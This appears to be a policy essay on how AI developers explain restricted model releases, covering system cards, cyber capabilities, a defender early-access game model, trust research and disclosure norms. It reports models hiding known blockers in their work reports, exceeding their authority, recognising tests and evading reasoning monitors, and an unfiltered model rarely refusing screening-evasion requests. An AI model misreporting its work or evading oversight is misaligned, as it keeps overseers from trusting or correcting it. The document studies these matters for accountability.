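OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra model than under the October plan. The release also made it possible to test OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. If the reason was the model's dishonesty and overreach, the next model should show less of both.

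*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those in which a model works through a task on its own. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The system card has a section on "Blocker Deception".

OpenAI withheld one model partly because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra, then seven weeks later released another that was also less honest in at least one respect. The two decisions may still be consistent. The earlier model's lapses may have been more frequent or more serious, its habit of exceeding its authority may have been the deciding factor, or OpenAI may have improved its monitoring enough to compensate. But the company may also have lowered its safety standard because it felt unable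 to hold back a second flagship. Publishing all three Astra models' scores on the same tests, along with the score required for release, would do much to show which explanation is right.

Even those scores would need careful interpretation. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that tests will probably become more misleading over time, so a steady score may indicate a decline. If that is right, developers will find it harder to justify releasing a model, and a bad result will be more informative than a good one.

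### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Outsiders have had more evidence to examine in the case of Mythos Preview. Besides the system card's claims about its hacking abilities, they had the repaired OpenBSD flaw that Willison had checked. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites two further results from outside the company. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from beginning to end. Mozilla used its early access to the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release.

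AISI's result is direct evidence about the harm Anthropic feared, and AISI has no stake in Anthropic's sales. But a simulation is a limited guide to a real network, where security staff may notice an intruder and respond. Mozilla's result concerns defence, but an attacker with the same model could presumably have found many of the same flaws. The result also supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the release, because the restriction gave Mozilla time to repair the flaws. The total of 271 is harder to interpret by itself, since it doesn't distinguish trivial flaws from ones an attacker could use.

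Withholding Mythos Preview could have protected people only if weaker models could not have found the same flaws. Mozilla reportedly found about ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model. This large gap persuasively suggests that weaker models would have missed many of them, although Mozilla may not have put the same time and money into both searches.

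A fair test of whether a weaker model can reproduce the finds should make it search the whole browser, because explaining what is wrong with a few lines already known to be faulty is far easier. The tester also has to count false alarms, since a model that flags all code as faulty will "find" every flaw. Even finding a flaw is less dangerous than turning it into a working attack. If a weaker model succeeded under fair conditions, that would badly damage Anthropic's case. The company would have little reason to object to the method, because it used the same kind of comparison in June, when it reported that much weaker models could match the most serious result of the Fable 5 bypass.

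Anthropic's account gives no threshold for the restriction. Its safety policy did not require one, and it named no other standard. OpenAI has published a threshold for cyberattacks. In September it judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws with little human guidance. Anthropic had said much the same of Mythos Preview. Yet OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and put GPT-6 Astra on general sale within days, withholding only its strongest cybersecurity abilities. The two developers had similar findings but chose quite different restrictions, so the findings alone don't explain either choice.

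### A model of early access for defenders

Landolt and colleagues try to work out which restriction does the most good. They treat a release as a game between a laboratory that has built a new model, a defender who repairs software and an attacker who exploits it. The laboratory moves first. It can release the model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to the defender alone for a chosen number of one-week rounds before the attacker gets it too. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and the others respond as well as they can.

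The defender and attacker then race over a small number of software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker has to find the flaw, either independently or by analyzing the patch, and write an exploit. The chance that each attempt at a step succeeds depends on which model that side has. Each week the attacker uses an exploit does up to one unit of damage to the defender, and less as more users install the patch.

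The laboratory cares about the defender's welfare, which is a negative number made up of this damage and the cost of the defender's own work. It also loses money while it holds the model back. Its payoff is

payoff = defender's welfare − (cost of delay per week × weeks of delay)

A short calculation shows why the defender needs a head start. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. In the paper, the attacker's weekly chance of finding a flaw is 0.31 with Mythos Preview and 0.22 with Opus 4.6, and the chance of then writing an exploit is 0.26 and 0.14. The table uses the paper's rates for each step to add up the average waits for a single flaw. It leaves out attackers who reverse-engineer patches.

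| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| The defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

The defender finishes first only in the middle row. If both sides get a better model, both speed up, but the attacker still finishes first because it has fewer steps to complete. The attacker also stays ahead if the model is withheld from everyone.

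The full game gives the same ranking. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview with two flaws at stake, the laboratory does best by giving the defender 24 rounds of exclusive access, or about 168 days. Compared with immediate public release, this improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units and cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Each week of delay is assumed to reduce the laboratory's payoff by 0.05 units, or 1.2 units in total, which leaves it with a net gain of 2.28 units.

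The figure of 24 weeks depends heavily on assumptions. Landolt and colleagues found no public data on what delay costs a laboratory, so they tried a range of values and based the main result on a value at which a temporary window is best. A higher cost shortens the window. With one flaw instead of two, the best window falls to 12 weeks. The probabilities are also estimates. They come from five simulated security experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, using published test scores and the developers' own system cards. The result therefore can't independently confirm what Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview.

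The case for some period of early access is stronger than the case for any particular length. When the researchers varied the probabilities to reflect disagreement within the panel, early access remained the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of trials, depending on the model. They say they identified a strategy rather than a precise duration.

The researchers also leave out several things that matter in practice. In the game, attackers stay one generation behind until the window closes, which assumes that no partner leaks access and no rival releases an equally capable model. The game also gives attackers either full access or none, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards after nine weeks and kept the less guarded version for approved partners. The researchers list safeguards and competition between laboratories as subjects for later work.

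Even so, a developer could use the approach to explain a restriction. The developer could publish its estimates of how fast defenders find and repair flaws, use them to set an end date, and revise the date as defenders make repairs. Critics could then dispute the estimates.

Outsiders could not infer the motive from the length of the window. In the formula, a long window can result from a laboratory's expectation of severe damage or from a low cost of delay, and delay costs little when paying customers already use all of a company's server capacity. Conversely, Landolt and colleagues point out that a laboratory that would lose a lot of money by waiting may choose a shorter window than would be best for society.

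### Reviewers who see unpublished evidence

Some of the evidence behind a safety reason is dangerous or confidential, and a developer can reasonably decline to publish it but still show it to reviewers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such review. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got access to the model on 26 October, three weeks before the launch, including versions with some or all of the biological safeguards removed. One early version without the outer filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

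Ordinary users would not have found the weakness, because every version with the full safeguards always refused the requests. SecureBio found it only because OpenAI gave it access to the model behind the filters. But SecureBio was checking safeguards on a model that OpenAI intended to sell, and no comparable outside report accompanied the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a broader review, covering the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it disagreed about the grounds. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far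 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

Even a careful reader of the public report alone would get too favourable a view of the monitoring. Halden may have good reasons not to publish the incidents, since they could show an attacker how to avoid detection. It can still avoid misleading people by letting the reviewer state publicly whether the withheld material strengthens or weakens Halden's case.

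METR reviewed the level of risk, not Anthropic's motives for its release decisions. Its disagreement about the grounds still matters for those decisions. If Anthropic's models were safe in July mainly because they could not do serious harm, that assurance weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic can't rely on it to explain the next release.

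## How stated motives affect public trust

Most people will never read a system card or repeat a test on a restricted model, so whether they believe a developer's reason for restricting it depends largely on what they already think of the developer. Terwel (2009), in *Origins and consequences of public trust*, studied the same problem with carbon capture and storage, which captures carbon dioxide at power plants and buries it in places such as empty gas fields. Few people can judge this technology on its merits, so Terwel expected the public to rely on their trust in the organisations involved.

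Psychologists have tested how a company's stated motive affects trust, typically by showing people a company's explanation for an environmental investment. Each group reads a different motive and then rates how honest or trustworthy the company seems. The results conflict, and none of the companies in the experiments described here makes AI.

### Trust in competence and trust in integrity

People can trust that an organisation has the knowledge and skill to do its job (competence) without trusting that it is honest and cares about the public's interests (integrity). For example, a bank might trust Halden, the invented company whose model finds security flaws, to measure the model's abilities accurately, but doubt that Halden would publish a result that hurt its sales.

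Terwel cites research suggesting that people judging one another give more weight to signs of skill than to signs of incompetence, but more weight to signs of dishonesty than to signs of honesty. If people judge companies the same way, a developer can't easily make up for one false statement with several true ones.

In two experiments, Terwel told students that an organisation either supported or opposed carbon capture. Students leaned towards the organisation's position when it seemed competent and away from it when it seemed dishonest. When the organisation seemed dishonest, their acceptance of carbon capture averaged 4.72 if it opposed the technology and 3.59 if it was in favour. If people react to warnings about AI in the same way, a warning from a developer with a reputation for dishonesty could make them take a real danger less seriously.

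An announcement of a restricted release can raise trust in a developer's competence while lowering trust in its honesty, or do the reverse. When Halden reports that its model broke into 14 of 20 payment systems, it also advertises its skill, so readers may think it more competent but less honest. OpenAI's admission that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor may have had the opposite effect. The admission did not make the company's training methods look good, and some readers may have believed it for that reason.

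### What people expect a company to say

People tend to value public-serving motives, such as protecting the environment, more than self-serving ones, such as profit. But they more readily believe a company that states a self-serving motive. A company may therefore have to choose between the reason people would like to hear and the one they expect. Researchers use the term "congruence" for the match between an organisation's stated motive and the motive people already attribute to it. Terwel hypothesised that congruence affects trust more than the motive's appeal does.

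Terwel first surveyed 264 Dutch people, recruited through newspaper and internet advertisements, about real organisations involved in carbon capture. Each person rated one of three environmental groups or one of three industrial companies. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 5.02 for the environmental groups and 4.27 for the companies. Perceived competence can't explain the gap, because the two groups' ratings were almost identical, at 4.67 and 4.65. Respondents thought the environmental groups were acting mainly for the public and the companies mainly for themselves, and this difference accounted statistically for the gap in trust. The survey doesn't prove that suspicion of the companies' motives caused the distrust, since people may also assume the worst about organisations they already dislike.

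The next study was an experiment in which 78 students at Leiden University read an argument for carbon capture from either environmental groups or industrial companies. The argument was either environmental (the technology would reduce acidification) or economic (it would help Dutch exports). In a pilot study, 30 students had found the two arguments about equally credible. Trust averaged 4.12 when the argument matched what people expected of the source and 3.55 when it did not. If this match made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance slightly more than one time in twenty, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

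The evidence is weaker still for companies. *Just say what they expect you to say* (Terwel, Harinck and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of the same experiment separately for each kind of organisation. Students rated environmental groups as clearly less honest when the groups argued from economics (3.75 against 4.64). They rated companies as somewhat more honest when the companies did so (3.58 against 3.03), but this difference and the difference in trust could easily have been due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that environmental groups lose credibility by talking about money than that companies gain it.

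Terwel's third study provides the main evidence about companies. In it, 51 students read a report in favour of carbon capture that came only from industrial companies. One group read two environmental arguments, another read two economic arguments, and the rest read one of each.

| Arguments the companies gave | Trust (1 to 7) | Perceived honesty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Two environmental | 2.84 | 2.92 |
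| Two economic | 3.84 | 4.29 |
| One of each | 4.10 | 4.00 |

Companies that gave only environmental arguments earned a full point less trust than companies that gave only economic ones. Adding an economic argument prevented this loss. The small differences between the last two rows were not statistically reliable, so Terwel did not show that a mixed explanation is better than a purely economic one. Each group also had only about 17 students, so the true effect could be much smaller than the one measured.

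Whether a stated motive is congruent depends on what the audience believes about the company, even if that belief is false. If the public wrongly assumed that Halden cared only about money, Halden might earn more trust by falsely claiming a commercial motive than by truthfully explaining its fear of criminals. Whether such trust is a good reason to require disclosure is a separate question.

### Suspicion of greenwashing

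Three later experiments seemed to strengthen Terwel's result. De Vries (2014), in *Pitfalls in the Communication about CO2 Capture and Storage*, invented an oil company, Baptiste Oil and Gas, that was investing in carbon capture. Leiden students read an extract from its website saying that it was investing "because of the natural environment" or "because of the profit". They then rated how strongly they suspected the company of greenwashing, the rough environmental equivalent of safety-washing.

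In all three experiments, students were much more suspicious of the company when it gave the environmental motive than when it gave the profit motive. In the first, students who read no motive were about as suspicious as those who read the environmental one. In the third, the company also denied the other motive, for example by saying it was not investing for profit. In the later two experiments, students who read the environmental motive were more likely to think the company was after publicity, customers or a better image, which seemed to explain some or all of their suspicion of greenwashing.

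De Vries, Terwel and two colleagues published the experiments in *Sustainability or profitability?* (2015). The journal version adds that the effect occurred mainly among people who were not naturally very sceptical of organisations. Very sceptical people may have distrusted the company whatever it told them.

But the way de Vries measured suspicion may have exaggerated the effect. The first experiment used a single question about whether the company was trying to improve its reputation by presenting itself as environmentally friendly. A company that talks only about profit isn't presenting itself that way, so students could answer "no" without finding it any more honest. The later experiments kept this question but added two others, about whether the company had a hidden agenda and whether it was pretending to be greener than it was.

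Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad repeated the second experiment in Norway with many more people (*Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited*, 2024). They registered their plan in advance, reworded the question about reputation to make the groups easier to compare, and added a version in which the company gave both motives. The table shows the average suspicion of greenwashing, on a scale from 1 to 7, in the original experiments and in the part of the Norwegian study that used the oil company.

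| Experiment | People | Environmental motive | Profit motive | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries, first | 57 | 5.50 | 3.56 | No motive: 5.79 |
| De Vries, second | 46 | 4.96 | 3.65 | None |
| De Vries, third | 54 | 5.17 | 3.43 | None |
| Løhre and colleagues | 262 | 4.30 | 4.41 | Both motives: 4.22 |

The difference almost disappeared in the Norwegian study. It had been about one standard deviation in de Vries's second experiment, which is very large for a change of wording. The Norwegian result was consistent with an effect in the same direction of at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. Løhre and colleagues found much the same when they tested an invented construction company that was developing carbon-negative concrete.

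In this study, people liked the company more when it gave an environmental motive than when it gave a profit motive, by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7. They liked it about as much when it gave both motives as when it gave only the environmental one. Admitting a profit motive alongside the environmental one therefore did not measurably worsen attitudes toward the company.

The replication has weaknesses too. Nearly half of the 516 participants failed to correctly identify the motive they had read, although excluding them gave similar results. The researchers had to rebuild some of the material from the published description. They also used a convenience sample of students and their friends and family, and carbon capture was less controversial in Norway in 2023 than in the Netherlands in 2010. Even so, the replication is a good reason not to rely on de Vries's finding that a public-serving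 motive makes a company look dishonest. It does not directly overturn Terwel's finding, because Løhre and colleagues measured suspicion and attitudes but not trust.

### When admitting self-interest did not help

Research on other energy projects gives less support for admitting self-interest. *Public trust in energy suppliers' communicated motives for investing in wind power* (Van Prooijen, 2019) reports three experiments on how people respond to an energy supplier's reasons for building wind power. Suppliers seemed more sincere and earned more trust when they expressed concern for the environment. Admitting a benefit to the company made no difference. Only an emphasis on lower costs for customers directly increased people's willingness to switch to a supplier.

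A year later, *Communicated and attributed motives for sustainability initiatives in the energy industry*, by van Prooijen, Bartels and Meester, found that admitting self-interest could do harm. The researchers recruited 117 people in the Netherlands through social media and showed them a web page by a fictional oil company that was cutting its own emissions. Every version gave an environmental motive. Some added that the company expected to save money, some that the law was getting stricter, and some both.

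Readers who learned of the financial motive thought the company's concern for the environment was less sincere (3.53 against 3.89 on a seven-point scale) and were more inclined to think it was exploiting environmental problems for its own benefit (4.63 against 4.08). The legal motive also lowered perceived sincerity, from 4.01 to 3.51, but did not make the company seem more selfish. People apparently concluded that the company was acting because it had to, which is less admirable than acting out of concern but better than acting out of greed.

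When OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it gave a motive closer to the legal one than to the financial one. Van Prooijen and colleagues' findings suggest that this explanation would make OpenAI itself seem less concerned about safety, but no greedier. The comparison is loose, because a law applies to everyone and readers can look it up, whereas outsiders knew little about what officials had asked OpenAI to do.

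### Why the results differ

An older study suggests that people react differently if they are already wondering about a company's motives. In *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003), the marketing researchers Forehand and Grier studied 160 students at a US West Coast university. They varied how obvious it was that a company would benefit from a socially useful project, and which motive the company publicly gave. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception*, students felt deceived only when the company stated its altruistic goals and left out its profit-seeking ones. Most of the sceptics had first thought about the company's interest in profit.

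Forehand and Grier also found, according to van Prooijen and colleagues' summary, that a company that admitted to acting out of self-interest as well as for the public benefit did better among people who had been prompted to think about its motives. People without that prompt preferred the company that mentioned only the public benefit. The admission may have made them suspicious when they would not otherwise have been.

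Van Prooijen and colleagues use this to explain the conflict between the energy studies. Carbon capture is unfamiliar and may seem risky, so people look for a hidden motive and are reassured when the company admits one. Wind power is popular, and it is easy to understand an oil company cutting its own emissions, so people are less inclined to look for a hidden motive. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the evidence is mixed. In the experiment with 78 students, Terwel asked about the organisations' likely motives before showing the argument, which could have prompted suspicion. But the procedure described for the experiment with 51 students includes no such question, and the effect on trust in companies was larger there.

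This explanation also fits the Norwegian replication poorly, since that study too used an oil company and carbon capture. People in Norway in 2023 may have been less wary of the technology, but they had not stopped suspecting oil companies, since their average suspicion of greenwashing was slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

Some of the conflict may arise because the studies measured different things. A company that admits to wanting a profit may seem more honest but less caring, so researchers could find that the same announcement raises or lowers trust depending on which they ask about. Terwel's trust questions were closely related to perceived honesty, whereas van Prooijen and colleagues asked whether the company's concern for the environment was sincere.

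Chance is another possible explanation. De Vries's three experiments had only 157 usable participants in total, and Terwel's two had 129. All of them were Leiden students reading about the same technology, and Terwel helped with de Vries's work, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. The best-supported conclusion is that mentioning a self-serving motive alongside a public-serving one usually did little harm in these studies and sometimes helped. The clearest exception was the oil company in van Prooijen and colleagues' work. The evidence that companies should talk only about profit is much weaker.

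### From energy companies to AI developers

AI companies' announcements reach security engineers, regulators and investors as well as undergraduates, and these professionals may already know about a developer's server costs or competitors. Forehand and Grier's results suggest that such readers will be more suspicious of an announcement that mentions only safety, because they will already be thinking about what the developer gains. Several of Anthropic's critics reacted this way to the limits on Claude Fable 5, but their public complaints are weak evidence of what other readers think.

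De Vries invented a company, Baptiste Oil and Gas, so that students' opinions of a real brand would not distort the results. But Anthropic and OpenAI have long public records, so readers bring different expectations to their announcements. A safety motive will seem congruent to someone who thinks of Anthropic as a company founded on worries about AI, but not to someone who thinks of it as a business preparing to sell shares.

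A reputation for good intentions may even make it riskier to admit a commercial motive. Løhre and colleagues describe research by Makov and Newman (2016), who found that people rated environmental projects more negatively when the company also profited from them. Makov and Newman used relatively green companies, such as the clothing brand Patagonia, and talk of profit may have been more jarring from them than from an oil company. The same problem might affect a developer known for its concern about safety but not one known mainly for its products.

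Safety warnings about AI also differ from environmental claims because describing a model as dangerous can advertise it, as Willison and others pointed out about Mythos. An oil company that talks about the climate may improve its image, but it does not make its oil sound more powerful. AI safety warnings will therefore probably meet more suspicion than environmental claims, especially if the developer does not acknowledge that it benefits from them.

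That prediction may be wrong for two reasons. First, readers may take the developer's lost sales as a sign that it is sincere. Second, some dangers don't attract customers. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software may impress them, but few will want one that deceives its users. Researchers could test this by showing people announcements about the same restricted model that differ only in whether the stated danger is a powerful ability or a defect.

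Surveys of trust in AI companies can't replace such an experiment. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative 2023 survey of Americans' trust in the government, AI companies and AI itself. People who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing down or banning advanced AI, and people who trusted the government more were more inclined to support regulation. If that pattern still holds, developers have a political reason to want the public's trust as well as a commercial one. But these findings are only correlations, and the survey predates the restrictions on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 by three years.

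Someone may generally have little trust in AI companies and still believe a particular warning, perhaps because a government laboratory has confirmed it. A poll about a restricted release would need to ask separately whether people believe the model is dangerous and why they think the developer restricted it. Asking only whether AI companies put safety before profit would miss anyone who thinks a company acted from both motives. The order of the questions could also matter, since asking about profit first might create the very suspicion being measured.

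### Three versions of one announcement

Suppose Halden gave only thirty banks access to its model, both because it feared criminals would misuse it and because it was short of servers. It could announce this decision in three ways.

- Safety only: "For now, we are offering our new model to thirty banks. It can find flaws in payment systems that criminals could use to steal money, and the banks need time to repair them."
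- Commercial only: "For now, we are offering our new model to thirty banks. It is expensive to run, and we do not have enough servers for more customers."
- Both: "For now, we are offering our new model to thirty banks. Criminals could use it to steal money, and the banks need time to repair their systems. We are also short of servers and would have had to limit access for a few months anyway."

The table applies each study's results to these announcements, assuming that most readers expect a company like Halden to care mainly about profit. Its predictions are extrapolated from studies of energy and other companies to an AI developer.

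| Study | Safety only | Commercial only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terwel, 51 students | Least trust | More trust | About as much trust as commercial only |
| De Vries | Most suspicion | Least suspicion | Not tested |
| Løhre and colleagues | Similar suspicion, better liked | Similar suspicion, less liked | Similar suspicion, better liked |
| Van Prooijen | More trust | No gain in trust | About as much trust as safety only |
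| Van Prooijen and colleagues | Seems more sincere | Not tested | Seems less sincere and more selfish |
| Forehand and Grier | Worst opinion among readers already thinking about profit | No clear prediction | Better opinion among those readers |

The version that gives both reasons does well in most rows. Either of the others would be riskier for Halden, because the studies disagree sharply about them. The safety-only version would reduce trust in Halden if Terwel is right about companies. If van Prooijen's wind-power results are a better guide, Halden would gain less trust with the commercial-only version than it could by mentioning the danger.

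The prediction from van Prooijen and colleagues is the main reason for Halden to hesitate over giving both explanations, but the financial motive in their study was an oil company's wish to save money, whereas Halden has run out of servers. Because a shortage limits what a company can do, readers might treat it more like the legal motive, which made the oil company seem less sincere but no more selfish. They would probably react worse if Halden admitted to keeping the model from rivals so that it could charge more. Even citing a shortage can sound like boasting, though, because it implies that many people want the product.

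The wording of the combined version may matter too. Halden tells readers that it would have limited access for a few months even without the danger, which is more informative than a vague reference to "operational factors". Terwel's mixed report gave one argument of each kind without explaining how much each had counted, so the experiment can't show whether readers would trust Halden more for the extra detail or focus on the word "anyway" and conclude that the danger was an excuse.

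These predictions concern readers' first impressions. Participants judged the company soon after reading its explanation, and the researchers did not then reveal a motive the company had left out. Anthropic's readers did learn of such a motive, from the leaked draft about the cost of serving Mythos. If Halden published the safety-only version and its server shortage leaked a month later, readers would have new evidence about its integrity, and Terwel's account suggests they would give it a lot of weight. An experiment could measure the damage by having participants rate the company, telling half of them about the shortage, and then asking everyone to rate it again.

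## Proposed norms for explaining release decisions

Halden, the invented company with thirty banks as customers, could explain its restricted release in one sentence or in a 200-page system card. A disclosure norm is a shared expectation about what the explanation should include. Nobody can fine a developer for ignoring a norm, but customers, researchers and journalists can notice what is missing and ask for it. Since 2019, researchers and industry groups have proposed several norms for AI releases, mostly to make the releases safer rather than to clarify the reasons for them.

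### Four things a developer can disclose

A norm can cover four kinds of information, which Halden might provide as follows.

- The restriction: only thirty banks may use the model, and only to test their own systems.
- The reasons: criminals could use the model to steal money, and Halden is short of servers.
- The evidence: the model broke into 14 of 20 copies of real payment systems.
- The procedure: Halden's safety team recommended the limit in March, an outside reviewer agreed, and the chief executive approved it.

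A developer can disclose any of these without the others. When Anthropic hid one of its limits on Claude Fable 5, affected users did not know there was a restriction to ask about. OpenAI gave two reasons for its secrecy about GPT-4 but did not explain how it weighed them.

Procedure can be the most useful of the four for judging motive. Outsiders can learn who took part, when they decided and which documents they had seen, even though they can't know what the directors were thinking. If Halden's finance director proposed the limit and the safety team heard about it afterwards, that would be better evidence of motive than any test score.

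A developer that announces a staged release should list the stages, because the term can be vague. The post *Staged release* notes that it had a clear meaning for GPT-2, when OpenAI published weaker versions before the full model. For models offered only through an API, it has no precise definition and generally means starting with a narrow release.

### Guidance from the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, was working on publication norms when OpenAI released GPT-2. OpenAI contributed to the project. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on that release, some member organisations were already trying out processes based on the work.

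The project led to Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which asks researchers to also report in their papers the contribution and motivation of the work, its possible consequences, and the computing power it used. The Partnership uses "motivation" mainly to mean the intended use of the research. A researcher who develops a way to manipulate video might mention face-swapping in films, so that readers can weigh that use against the risk of non-consensual deepfakes. The researcher could comply fully without mentioning that an employer hoped to sell the method. The Partnership also left product launches largely for future work, including the development of common protocols for responsible deployment.

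Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) contains 22 guidelines. For frontier models, it recommends staged releases, with access restricted at first until developers have demonstrated adequate safeguards. Restriction is therefore the default, so a developer such as Halden would have to justify expanding access rather than restricting it. That may be why the guidelines require a lot of evidence about safety and very little explanation of restrictions.

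A year later the Partnership on AI published separate checklists for different kinds of release. For a frontier model with restricted access, baseline practice is to publish the testing methods, results and known gaps, along with "key ingredients" such as the model's size and the approach to training data. Developers may leave out ingredients that would be dangerous to share. The Partnership also expects them to have an internal process for deciding, among other things, when not to release a model, but telling the public about that process is only a recommended extra. None of the 22 guidelines calls for developers to give their reasons for restricting a model, commercial or otherwise.

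The Partnership on AI asks developers that keep a model entirely to themselves to publish even less. Its checklist for closed development omits the guideline on public reporting. The item on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, still directs developers to follow public-reporting guidance "below" that the checklist doesn't contain.

The Partnership adds requirements as a model becomes more capable and more widely available, which makes sense if the aim is to protect users. But Halden would then owe the public less information if it withheld its model from everyone than if it offered the model to thirty banks. That is reasonable for a prototype but harder to defend for a finished model that a company uses every day, like some of the unreleased models that worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI.

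### Boards that review releases

Stanford researchers suggested in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access to a model. If such a board had chosen the partners for Project Glasswing, critics would have had less reason to suspect Anthropic of choosing the customers it most wanted.

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, worked out a similar idea in more detail. Their board would handle requests from outside researchers:

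1. The developer announces which models are available and which research it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher submits a short proposal, stating what kind of access the work needs and how to manage its risks.
3. At least three board members review the proposal, including the developer.
4. The board recommends approval, rejection or deferral, and the developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher access.

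The developer could overrule the board, but the wider community would know it had. This is a mild requirement, since Liang and colleagues do not say that the developer must give its reasons. It could still be effective, because a company that rejected a critic's proposal against the board's advice would face questions it could otherwise avoid.

They also want each stage of a release to depend on conditions, such as enough time for analysis and a passing score on a safety test. A developer that published these conditions would in effect publish its exit condition. They do not specify how much of the board's own work should be public, but they favour transparency unless there are compelling reasons for confidentiality.

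The main limitation is that Liang and colleagues addressed access for research and expressly left out products, whereas the disputes over Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 were about commercial access. A board that judges scientific merit would not be well placed to decide which of two rival banks gets a security tool first.

A company could also create its own board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that such a board could write the company's release strategy, review the risks of particular models or commission an outside review. Its influence would depend partly on whether its decisions were binding. An internal board can see confidential material that outsiders can't, including server forecasts and sales plans. But the public learns nothing from its work unless the company publishes some of it.

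### Responsible Access Policies

The most detailed proposal on access comes from Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*. They found that developers' decisions about access were often "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical support". OpenAI's safety framework at the time, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. They proposed that each developer add a Responsible Access Policy to its framework. Under such a policy, a developer would take roughly these steps:

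1. List the styles of access it could offer, such as chat, fine-tuning (further training by the customer) or downloadable weights, and the groups that might receive them.
2. Test what the model can do under each style of access, and how easily users could get around its safeguards.
3. Assess the goals, skill, time and resources of each group.
4. Set the styles of access against the groups in an Access Assessment Matrix, and judge the risks and benefits of each combination.
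5. Decide according to commitments made in advance about when to grant or withdraw access, how strong the evidence must be and who is accountable.
6. Report the decision, and review it as the technology and its uses change.

If the evidence is unclear, the developer can first offer the model to a group through a closely monitored API and see how people use it.

A simple matrix for Halden might look like this.

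| Group | Chat with safeguards | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| The thirty banks | Low risk; offered | Moderate risk, large benefit; offered |
| Two hundred smaller banks | Low risk; not offered | Moderate risk, large benefit; not offered |
| General public | Low risk; not offered | High risk; not offered |

Danger explains why Halden keeps the full model from the public, but not why the smaller banks get no access, since Halden gave them the same risk rating as the thirty banks it admitted. It also doesn't explain why the public can't use the chat version. Halden must have another reason, and a reader might guess that it is short of servers. A published matrix can therefore reveal a commercial reason that the developer never mentioned, but only if the ratings are honest. Halden could hide the shortage by rating the smaller banks as riskier.

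Kembery and Reed warn that a company may choose a form of access because it attracts more paying customers, even if it also helps malicious users. But they don't ask developers to disclose such commercial motives. Their example concerns a company that opens a model too widely, whereas critics of Anthropic suspected the company had commercial reasons to restrict one.

Their proposal comes closest of those here to covering all four kinds of information, but the public might not see all of it. They suggest a long report on each decision, covering the tests, the risks and benefits, and the circumstances in which the decision would change, along with a shorter public document containing only the main points. Halden could follow this advice and include its exit condition only in the long report. A companion paper, *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024), is firmer and calls for companies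 to publish their criteria for widening access, withdrawing it and not releasing a model at all.

Some researchers would rather keep commercial reasons out of release decisions than have developers disclose them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) examines models with downloadable weights and finds no commonly adopted standard for when to release them. It proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety rather than "ideology or commercial pressure". Without disclosure, however, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had based its decision on safety.

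### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

Most of these proposals describe what developers should do, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured what 13 developers disclosed, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, from public sources. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then respond.

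The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. It fell partly because the researchers made the test harder by replacing more than half of the indicators and making others stricter. But some companies had also stopped disclosing certain information.

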